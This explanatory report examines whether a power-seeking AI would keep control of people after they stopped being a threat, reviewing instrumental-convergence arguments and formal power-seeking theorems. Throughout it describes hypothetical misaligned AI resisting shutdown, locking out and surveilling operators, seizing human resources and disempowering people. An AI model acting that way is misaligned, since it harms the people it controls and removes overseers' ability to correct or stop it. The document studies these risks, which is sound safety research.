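# Would a power-seeking AI keep control of people after they stopped being a threat?

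## What is the question, and what must one know to follow it?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and gaining power. Researchers have used it since the late 2000s to argue that an advanced AI system could seek control over people without any ill will toward them. The argument mostly concerns how such control would begin, which is a separate question from how long it would last.

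Suppose an AI system runs a data centre, and its operators can switch it off. It pursues a goal they did not intend, and it expects them to stop it once they notice. So it takes control of them by locking them out of the machines, reading their messages and deciding what they may do. Some years later, copies of the system run in a thousand places, the operators have forgotten most of what they knew, and nobody could switch it off even if it stopped controlling people. The question is whether it would still keep control of them.

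Whether the AI would keep control depends on why it wanted it. If it only wanted to avoid shutdown, keeping control would use resources and no longer benefit it. If it also wanted the electricity that the operators were using, it would still have a reason to keep control.

### Agents, goals and drives

An agent is, roughly, a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals (Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives an everyday example. You want to travel to New York, so you buy a flight, check when it leaves and get up early to pack. If you value being in New York for its own sake, that is a final goal. Buying the ticket is an instrumental goal, which you pursue only because it helps with something else. If the trip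 falls through, you have no further use for the ticket. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it has goals that its makers did not intend and would not want.

Much of the theory assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. For each option, such an agent gives every possible outcome a number (its utility) for how well it serves the agent's goals, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2009) defended the assumption with an example about circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove faults like that. Tarsney also adopts the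 assumption but is sceptical that optimisation must turn every agent into an expected-utility maximiser, and real AI systems may well not fit the assumption.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, lists them:

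- to improve itself
- to be rational
- to preserve its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes
- to prevent counterfeit utility, as when a chess robot raises its own count of games won without playing any
- to protect itself
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently

Omohundro's recurring example is a chess robot that could come to harm people in two different ways. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win games. It cannot win if somebody unplugs it, so it has reason to prevent that, and if it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has reason to stop the roboticist permanently. The robot would also play better with more computing power and more money. Where other people hold these, it can get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder, and nothing in its goal counts against murder.

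The usual definition of the idea comes from the philosopher Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A convergent instrumental value is something that makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", from which Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. The examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they feel an urge to file. In the data-centre case, an agent that controls people for an instrumental reason should stop when the reason lapses, much as people would stop filing returns if the tax office closed. An agent with an urge to control people might continue anyway.

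The definition also has a gap. Thorstad (2026), in the sceptical paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that it joins two claims: that some things would help with most goals, and that agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. The catastrophic version of the argument needs a third claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The case for lasting control needs still more, since an agent might have reason to take power but no reason to keep it.

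### One goal, two motives

Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, a system that reasons far better than any human, with a single final goal of calculating the digits of pi. That goal doesn't involve people, but in many situations the system would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself and its goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that "human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

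So one harmless-looking goal gives the agent two motives for control. The threat motive is to control people because they could shut the agent down, alter or replace it, or build a rival. The resource motive is to control people, or what they use, because this helps the agent achieve its goal with less effort, sooner or more fully. Bostrom writes that people "might" be threats but are "certainly" resources. The two differ because the danger people pose depends on what they know and can reach, which can change, while their bodies and power stations consist of usable matter and energy regardless of what they know.

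Bostrom adds that the agent might behave well as long as cooperation served its goal, and turn on people as soon as it expected to compute more digits by destroying them. By the same reasoning, an agent of this kind bears no grudges and would leave people alone if it came to expect more digits from doing so.

It is hard to tell an agent's motive from what it takes. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI players to play hide and seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them and use them to get over the hiders' defences. The ramps were of no obvious use to the hiders themselves. Locking them away was closer to disarming the seekers than to hoarding, although it looks like hoarding, and the hiders would have had no reason to touch a ramp if there had been no seekers.

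### Power, control and killing

Power, in the broad sense, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Tarsney observes that most of the proposed convergent goals fall under this definition, because an agent that survives, knows more and owns more can do more. An agent can gain this kind of power without interfering with anyone. For example, the superintelligence Bostrom describes could send probes to gather matter from uninhabited parts of space.

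Controlling people is narrower. It means deciding what they can do, and it need not involve force. In the extreme case it becomes disempowerment, where people can no longer steer their own future, whether or not they survive. Clark lists four ways an agent could respond to people's standing power to change its goal or shut it down: comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the power, or remove them. Making itself indispensable and influencing people can both leave everyone alive and well, with an off switch that still exists but nobody will ever press. Clark's argument covers only agents that expect no benefit from oversight. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep them able to intervene.

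Killing is a separate outcome, and researchers who think an AI takeover is possible do not assume that it would follow. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of the people then alive, in expectation, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. It names three main causes of death: killing would help the AI seize or keep power, its industrial expansion would destroy what people need to live, or it would want people dead. The question of whether the AI would later give up control applies only to cases where people survive without power.

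### Four reasons to keep hold

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bostrom's agent expects to compute 1,000 more batches of digits if nobody interferes. If people have a 10 per cent chance of switching it off before it computes any of them, leaving them alone yields 900 batches on average. Controlling them removes the danger but uses computing time that could have produced 20 batches, which leaves 980, so the agent takes control. If the danger then disappears for good, control still yields 980 batches but releasing people yields 1,000, so the agent releases them.

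In Clark's general version, the agent's expected loss from people's power is the chance that they use it times the loss if they do. When that expected loss is low enough, managing people is no longer worth it to the agent. In the example, this happens at a 2 per cent chance of shutdown. A pure threat motive therefore weakens as the danger shrinks, but four things could still keep control going.

People could become dangerous again. People under close guard may have almost no chance of switching the agent off, but only because they are guarded. The agent has to weigh the chance they would have after release, and this residual threat may be much larger. Clark's result does not settle the point, because it compares agents that face different levels of danger and does not follow one agent through time. Tarsney mentions the worry that a superintelligent agent would wipe people out or enslave them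 so that they could not threaten its power later. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* raises the more specific danger that people left alone might create other AIs.

A power-seeking AI might control people because their resources are useful to it, whether or not they were ever a threat. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to keep acquiring resources, since extra matter and energy can serve almost any goal once technology is good enough. Strictly, this is a reason to hold the resources, but it becomes a reason to control people when they live on those resources, would take them back, or do work that the AI needs.

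Giving up control of people could take a lot of resources. For example, an agent that has rebuilt the power grid around its own command would have to rebuild it again before people could run it. But it would only have to do this once, while keeping control would use resources for as long as it lasted. An agent that looks far enough ahead should therefore find that giving up control takes fewer resources than keeping it.

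Training could also have made the agent value control for its own sake. Carlsmith notes that this might happen because having power went along with good performance during training. This would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended goal in new situations. Thorstad recounts a small example in which an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another agent could come to pursue control in the same way. Thorstad doubts that systems with broad training would go wrong so crudely. If one did, control would be a final goal for it rather than an instrumental one, and the tax-return comparison would no longer apply.

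The table puts the four reasons into the same invented numbers, starting from an agent that already holds control.

| Reason to keep control | Value of keeping control | Value of letting go | If the threat is gone for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would have a 5% chance of shutting it down after release | 980 | 950 | Control ends, because the 5% falls to zero |
| People's resources add 300 batches | 1,280 | 1,000 | Control continues as before |
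| Release costs 50 batches | 980 | 950 | Control continues until release becomes cheap enough |
| The agent values control itself as much as 50 batches | 1,030 | 1,000 | Control continues, even though it costs digits |

### Taking the threat out

The predictions differ, which suggests a test of removing the threat and seeing how much power-seeking remains. In a philosophical argument, this means dropping the premise that people can switch the agent off and checking whether the conclusion still follows. In the theorems about power-seeking, it means deleting shutdown from the mathematical model. In experiments on language models, it means removing any sign that someone plans to replace the model.

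Omohundro's list of drives is a good first case to test. Suppose that no person could ever harm, alter or unplug the chess robot. It would still have reason to protect itself from fire and flood, but no longer from the roboticist, and it would not need to defend its utility function from people. Its drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently would be as strong as before, and Omohundro takes efficiency as far as making every atom count towards the goal. On paper, then, much of the original argument still holds when people are no longer a threat. It is much less clear whether the remaining drives are strong enough to make an agent keep control of people, since that depends on what their resources are worth to the agent and on what else it values.

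The test is easy to get wrong because the agent itself must expect no threat, now or later. If an experimenter tells a model that nobody will shut it down today, the model may not believe this, or may still expect to be shut down tomorrow. Anything it then does to gain control could still be a response to a threat it expects.

An AI might keep control of people after they had truly stopped being a threat because their resources were useful, because letting go had downsides for it, or because training had taught it to value control. A second comparison, with an agent that never faced danger from people and doesn't control them, helps to separate these explanations. This agent would have reason to take control if people's resources were worth having, but not if the downsides of letting go were the only reason to keep control. An agent that had learned to value control would also try to take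 it, even where control gained it nothing else.

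## Do the theorems about power-seeking need a threat?

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case in prose, and sceptics have replied that the fear of power-seeking machines comes from imagining them as people. Since the mid-2010s, several researchers have looked for proofs instead. Proofs are useful for testing whether power-seeking depends on a threat, because the model has to include anything the agent might be reacting to. A reader can therefore remove the threat from the model and check whether the result still holds.

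Most of this work builds on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proved that in many simple environments, the best way to pursue most goals is to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

### States, rewards and power

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. The world is in one of a finite number of states. In each state the agent has some actions available, and each action leads to a next state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function, which represents the agent's final goal, assigns each state a number that the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one at γ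 = 0.5, and about nine tenths as much at γ = 0.99. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the agent the highest possible discounted total. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

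V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s when its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't change where it starts. E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a state that the agent can never leave, it gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power there is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, its power is 2/3, because the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

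This measure of power is narrower than the everyday sense. It measures what the agent could achieve for itself and has no term for anyone else. It also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win.

### One case in ten

Suppose a robot in a hall can either switch itself off permanently or go through a door into a corridor, choose one of nine rooms and stay there forever. It has ten possible end states. Suppose also that every state has a different reward, assigned at random.

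If the robot barely discounts the future, its one step in the corridor hardly matters, and it should head for the end state with the highest reward. When rewards are assigned at random, that state is shutdown one time in ten. If the robot counts only the next step's reward, it compares shutdown with the corridor, and each has an even chance of having the higher reward. So the robot's tendency to stay switched on depends on how much it discounts the future as well as on the number of rooms.

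Turner and colleagues generalise this kind of counting. They take any reward function and list every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. An action is favoured in "most" cases if, on every such list, at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative. Every reassignment counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with that goal. They prove that, for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, optimal policies tend not to settle permanently in any particular state. A robot might still idle for a while in the middle of a room and then move on, but it cannot leave shutdown, so to avoid staying there it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

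Nobody in this model threatens the robot. There is no operator who could switch it off, and shutdown is just another state the robot can enter. Turner and colleagues also apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player, but the proof treats the ghosts only as part of how the maze works. Death counts against a move because it leads to a single "game over" screen, while other moves leave thousands of lasting outcomes within reach.

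The example also works without shutdown. If three of the nine rooms are behind a door on the left and six are behind a door on the right, a patient robot should go right in six deals out of nine, although nothing in its world is dangerous. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase right away, because breaking it leaves fewer options.

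### Would an agent keep people as an option?

The theorems therefore imply power-seeking in this sense even without a threat. Whether they imply that an agent has reason to control people depends on how control would affect the agent's options.

Suppose an agent controls people who can no longer harm it. If release were permanent, it would close off every outcome that requires control, whereas an agent that held on could still release them later. Counting options then favours holding on. But an agent that could take back control whenever it liked would lose almost no power by releasing them. Turner and colleagues prove that when two states can each be reached from the other in one step with certainty, their power differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that is at most 0.01. They do not apply this result to the control of people,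 but it fits this case.

So wanting to keep its options open would give an AI a reason to keep control of people only if releasing them would be hard to reverse. The obvious reason it might be hard is that free people could organise and resist, but being able to do that is close to still being a threat.

The action that gains more power is not always the best one. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. Under random rewards, the action that gains less power is best two thirds of the time, because the extra options are a detour for most goals.

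### From options to other people's resources

Extrapolating from the shutdown result, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them. But they write that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. Their model has only one agent. People could be part of its environment, but the model would not measure their loss of power. Even for a single agent, the prediction can fail because, as Tarsney notes, many sets of options have no clear ranking by power.

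An earlier theorem does concern resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions. The agent acts in every region, can move resources between regions, and adds up the value it places on each region's final state. Suppose it is indifferent to one region, valuing all its final states equally. If the agent can extract more resources from that region than the extraction uses up, and the surplus would let it do better elsewhere than it could without the region's resources, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

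The agent takes the region's resources even if it cares a little about what happens there. For example, it takes them if the worst possible outcome in the region would lose it 5 units of value and the resources would add 8 units elsewhere. In this model, nobody in the region can threaten the agent by fighting back or switching it off, so its only motive is to gain resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, then use that energy to change another bit from 0 to 1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it burns all or all but one of the bits there, as long as enough zeros remain elsewhere. If it cares about a region, it sets bits there to 1 and burns most of the rest.

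Thorstad, whose objections to the shutdown theorem come up below, also responds to this theorem in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He accepts the result for indifferent agents but finds it unsurprising, comparing it to the way people grind coffee beans every morning without a thought for the beans' welfare. The agent's concern for each region is a number set by hand in the model. Designers could make the number for the human region large, and the agent would then prefer to carry resources there.

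That is a good answer to the fear that people would lose what they live on, but a weaker answer about control. In the toy universe, an agent that cares a great deal about a region rearranges it to suit the agent's own values. The wishes of the people living there count only as far as those values include them, so people could end up rich and still powerless.

The model has other limits. Its agent stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes the agent's own survival awkward to represent. The agent also finds the best strategy, however complicated, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that an agent with bounded abilities might not.

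### Three objections to the shutdown theorem

In the later paper, Thorstad names the three claims from the previous section: Goal Realization (some things help with most goals), Goal Pursuit (agents will pursue those things) and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (they will do so to the point of disempowering humanity). What Turner and colleagues prove is closest to Goal Realization, where the thing that helps is keeping options open. They also prove something like Goal Pursuit for an optimal agent whose rewards are assigned at random. Thorstad gives three reasons to think that they do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

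Thorstad calls the first problem premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe needs to show that agents would try to disempower people, but the theorem shows that they would avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks this mainly answers a later question, whether people could stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them. An agent could also seek power, as the theorem defines it, for kind purposes such as saving the whales.

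Defenders can reply that the theorem also covers agents with harmless goals, and that an agent that stops its operators from using the off switch has already taken some power from them, whatever it wants to do next. I think this reply succeeds for the off switch, but it depends on the operators being a threat to the agent. The robot in the hall avoids shutdown by walking through a door, and it would have to control somebody only if somebody else held the switch. Once nobody does, it can stay on without interfering with anyone. It would still prefer to keep its options open, but Turner and colleagues have not connected that preference to disempowering people. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could even close options, by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

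In a second objection, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave, and all it does there is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and the alternative is the nine rooms, a patient agent with randomly assigned rewards should enter Dreamland in ten cases out of eleven. So a trivial change to the environment makes permanent retirement attractive, by the same counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

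Thorstad argues that defenders face a dilemma. If they accept that agents would go to Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states on a diagram was never good evidence about what agents would do.

The second option is better, and the theorem still holds under it. We can count just the outcomes that the agent's goal distinguishes. If the agent does not care how many sheep it has counted, the 90 states are one outcome, and retirement is again best in one case out of ten. But we then have to find out which differences real agents care about, and we cannot derive that from the mathematics. The same difficulty affects any attempt to compare the number of futures in which an agent controls people with the number in which it does not, because both groups can be divided as finely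 as we like.

The third objection is the most fundamental. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less will shut down. Most ways of reassigning those values among the outcomes would have made it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. We can learn something from the reassignments only if we assume the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad doubts this, using the example of helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, which Thorstad values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't show that Thorstad was ever likely to become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the possible actions, many more shuffles of the values favour crime, yet Thorstad is no more likely to commit a crime, because a good upbringing doesn't assign values at random, and neither does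 competent training.

Turner and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. A stronger reply is that training may not cover every situation. Thorstad's upbringing taught him not to rob old ladies, but an AI system may one day face choices on which its training gave it no correction at all. In those cases, the shuffled values may be serious possibilities. This reply shifts the argument from optimal agents to trained ones.

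### What changes when agents are trained

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Turner, argues that reward changes a system during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it. Training therefore does not simply make the reward function the agent's goal. An AI that found a button for giving itself reward would not necessarily press it if training had never strengthened thoughts about getting reward for its own sake. So a theorem about agents that maximise a given reward function does not directly predict how trained systems will behave.

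*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It instead requires the agent's decision procedure to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing the procedure's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. In the paper's simplified Pac-Man, the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If the settings give death a value of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a player that chooses the highest value dies. Swapping the 10 with the value of either fruit makes the player survive, so each setting that leads to death can be changed into two others that lead to survival. More generally, if n different swaps redirect the procedure and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller.

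Even quite unintelligent procedures qualify. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses death does not qualify, because no setting changes its choice.

The tendency towards survival belongs to agents whose settings assign values to final outcomes rather than directly to actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider the opening of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five possible actions, and imagine that four of them are fatal. A procedure that assigns values directly to actions will usually pick one of the four and die, while one that assigns values to final outcomes will usually survive. Turner and Tadepalli say that agents that value actions directly seem less worrying, though also less useful.

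Turner and Tadepalli also expect power-seeking to increase with ability. DQN, an early deep-learning system for playing Atari games, explores too poorly to get out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its rewards can't make it leave. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far better, and changing which items earn points should change where it goes. Most of the possible final screens lie outside the first room, so most choices of reward should lead a capable player to leave. The argument would be the same if the room were safe. To extend it to advanced AI, Turner and Tadepalli must also assume that different training rewards would give a system different internal goals. They label this as speculation.

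*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) replies most directly to the worry about shuffled values. It considers all the goals that fit what the agent did in training. For example, in CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

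Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a state that it never met in training and let it choose between shutting down and carrying on. The proof has three steps:

1. Training fixes the agent's behaviour only in the states it visited, so one can swap the rewards of unvisited states and still have a goal that fits the training.
2. Take any such goal for which shutdown is best, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent can return to again and again. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect the other repeatedly, so if it is patient enough, carrying on is now best.
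3. If n states can take part in such a swap, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour carrying on. The share of goals that avoid shutdown is then at least n/(n + 1).

With nine such states, the share is nine in ten, the same as for the robot in the hall. The improvement is that the shuffling now happens only where training did not determine the goal.

Krakovna and Kramar state the assumptions their result needs. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random, with equal probability, from all the goals that fit. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the agent must care enough about the future. No reward may be negative, which rules out goals for which carrying on would be worse than nothing. The agent must also be unable to return from the new state to any state it saw in training.

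The random pick is the hardest of these assumptions to believe. An agent that has learned to shut down on request in a thousand different offices has probably learned something like "shut down when asked", which also covers the next office, rather than a separate value for each one. Swapping the values for unfamiliar offices would then break that pattern. Thorstad's point about upbringing applies here. The CoinRun agent also learned a general pattern, but it was the wrong one. Neither case looks like a random pick, and a proof that assumes one can't show how often training produces the right pattern.

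The assumption that the agent faces a situation unlike those in its training is easier to accept when the question is about lasting control. No earlier system would have governed people who could no longer threaten it, and developers could have prepared the AI for this only through simulations and written descriptions. If training leaves the AI's goals undetermined in any situation, it probably does so in this one. But Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns only whether the agent would shut itself down, and an agent could keep running while leaving everyone else free.

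## When does gaining power mean taking it from other people?

An agent can stay switched on and keep its options open without taking anything from anyone. To work out when its gains in power would reduce people's power, we need a model in which people have power too. Tarsney ends by asking for such a model. His framework has only one agent, but it shows what a model with several would need to add.

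### Power as a choice of lotteries

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses the branch, at others chance determines it, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. For example, if an AI plans to bid for computing time, its lottery might be a 0.7 probability of finishing its calculation and a 0.3 probability of failing. An agent has more power when its possible plans give it a larger set of lotteries to choose from.

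This framework assumes less about goals than the shutdown theorem does. The agent only gives each final outcome a utility and maximises expected utility. It doesn't collect rewards step by step or discount the future. To represent our ignorance of its goals, Tarsney draws the utilities at random, with no bias towards any outcome. He rules out no assignment of utilities in advance except those that value every outcome equally, because the agent must care about something.

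One set of lotteries is clearly larger than another if it contains everything in the other and more. Tarsney calls this inclusion. For example, an AI that obtains a password, and loses nothing by having it, can do everything it could do before and also read some files. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set. It isn't certain to, because the extra lotteries may be useless to it, which would leave it indifferent between the two sets.

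The second relation, interiority, requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can set the probability of each anywhere between 0.3 and 0.4. With more computing power, it could set each anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. It could then raise the probability of an outcome it wants to 0.6 instead of 0.4, or cut the probability of one it wants to avoid to 0.2 instead of 0.3. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes gains something, so it is certain to choose the larger set. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

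Tarsney points out that survival roughly fits the first relation, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left and could usually have had the same one by surviving and doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power come closest to helping with every goal. All of this holds even if nobody threatens the agent. But real choices rarely fit either relation, because they usually close off some possibilities while opening others.

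### Where ranking by power fails

Tarsney proves that there is no way to score every situation for power so that agents with random goals always tend to choose the higher score. His counterexample works with any number of outcomes from three up. With four outcomes, the agent chooses between two kinds of power, a veto and a boost. A veto lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. A boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get from each power.

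| Agent's goal | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the other three are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the other three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent with a single bad outcome prefers the veto, and the agent with a single good outcome prefers the boost. Tarsney's assumptions allow nearly all randomly drawn goals to be of the first kind, or nearly all to be of the second. So whichever option a ranking puts first, goals can be drawn in a way that makes most agents choose the other.

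Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it would be content with nearly any future except being shut down. It wants power to prevent shutdown, so once people can't shut it down, power over them adds nothing. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible, and counts anything much short of that as nearly worthless, is "hard to please" and could use more power however safe it was. We therefore have to know something about an agent's goals to predict whether it would keep control after people stopped being a threat.

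The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has nearly absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power gets an expected utility of 1 in both rows of the table. The easy-to-please agent gains nothing, because it could already get that with the veto, but no agent does worse. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the lotteries available, nearly absolute power is nearly as good. So Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for AI agents with a real chance of dominating everyone. It would be much less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful cannot hope for anything close to absolute power and trying for it is risky.

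The same smoothness that supports the argument for taking power also limits how much an agent would lose by giving some back. Suppose an AI could still bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 0.99 after releasing the people it controlled. Keeping control of them could then add at most 0.01 to its expected utility, on a scale where its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. This limit applies only if the outcomes it wants are compatible with people being free. An AI that wants to cover all land with computers, for example, can't also leave people their farms.

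### Shared power and divided power

Under Tarsney's definition of power, one agent can gain power without another losing any. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would go along with anything else one of them suggested. Each can bring about any order with certainty, so each has absolute power over the pizza.

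If the friends wanted different toppings and refused to defer, this would no longer be possible. One person could be sure of getting anchovies only if nobody else could prevent it. Power is then at least partly rivalrous, meaning one agent has more of it only if another has less. Tarsney thinks an agent seeking power in such conditions would also, to some extent, be seeking to disempower others. He leaves open exactly when this holds.

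The example also shows how much an agent's power depends on what other people are disposed to do. In the data centre from the start of this report, the operators have forgotten most of what they knew. If they have also come to do whatever the AI suggests, the AI could unlock the doors and lose almost no power. The operators would gain little power unless the AI were also disposed to defer to them. Each of the friends has power because the others would give way, but an AI with a fixed goal of its own might not.

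### Models with people in them

Stavrianos, who worked with Turner on extending the theorems to several agents, noted an intuition that most sufficiently advanced agents would fight over resources, but no clear way to formalise it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalised part of it in their model of regions and resources, which they built partly to test claims that advanced AI would leave people alone or prefer to trade with them.

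They also prove a weaker version of their theorem that an agent strips a region it is indifferent to when the surplus helps it elsewhere. The weaker version requires only a way of extracting resources that returns at least as much as it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy it took to make them. In that case, at least one of the agent's best strategies extracts resources from the region, but leaving the region alone may be just as good. So an agent that could completely satisfy its goal with what it already had would have no reason to take more.

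The model also predicts that an agent would trade with the people in a region as long as trade brings in more resources than taking them would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade might be the easiest way to get resources from people, but only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

In this model, people's ability to fight back would make taking their resources less worthwhile, so an agent would have more reason to take from them once they stopped being dangerous. But the motive to control people because they are a threat fades as they become harmless. An agent with both motives might stop keeping people under guard at about the time it stopped needing to bargain with them.

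Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can handle other agents only by assuming that the main agent has some general way of predicting the effects of its actions, whether or not a region has anyone in it. The model treats people as part of the environment, with no choices to make, and doesn't measure how much power they have left. It can show that an agent would use up what people live on, with a gain that depends on how much the agent would give up by sparing them, but it can't show that the agent would benefit from having people obey it.

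In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) measure the power of two agents together, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The agents move around a small maze with 31 open cells, and in the first experiments they can pass through each other. The human first learns the best way to behave for each of many randomly drawn goals, while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's behaviour and train the AI against it. They reason that an advanced AI would learn so much faster than people that human behaviour would seem fixed by comparison. They draw the two agents' goals independently of each other.

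The two agents can occupy 961 combinations of positions in the maze. For each combination, Harris and Suo calculated each agent's power using an adapted version of the measure from the shutdown theorem. They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' power across all the combinations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents' power rose and fell perfectly in step, and −1 would mean that it moved in exactly opposite directions.

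| Planning horizon | Agents can pass through each other | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases. For example, with short horizons and no blocking, the human's power was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction with more ways to go, even though the human hadn't moved.

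Agents with short horizons blocked each other when they stood side by side, and both lost power, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. But a far-sighted AI had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo saw signs of this appear fairly abruptly as they raised γ above about 0.9.

These results show two ways people can lose power to an AI. While the agents could pass through each other, the human did worse when the AI had more options. But the AI's power hardly depended on where the human was, so it had little to gain from holding the human back. Once they could block each other, the AI gained from having a human it could confine. That human couldn't harm it or switch it off, so this is a small example of an agent that would benefit from controlling someone harmless.

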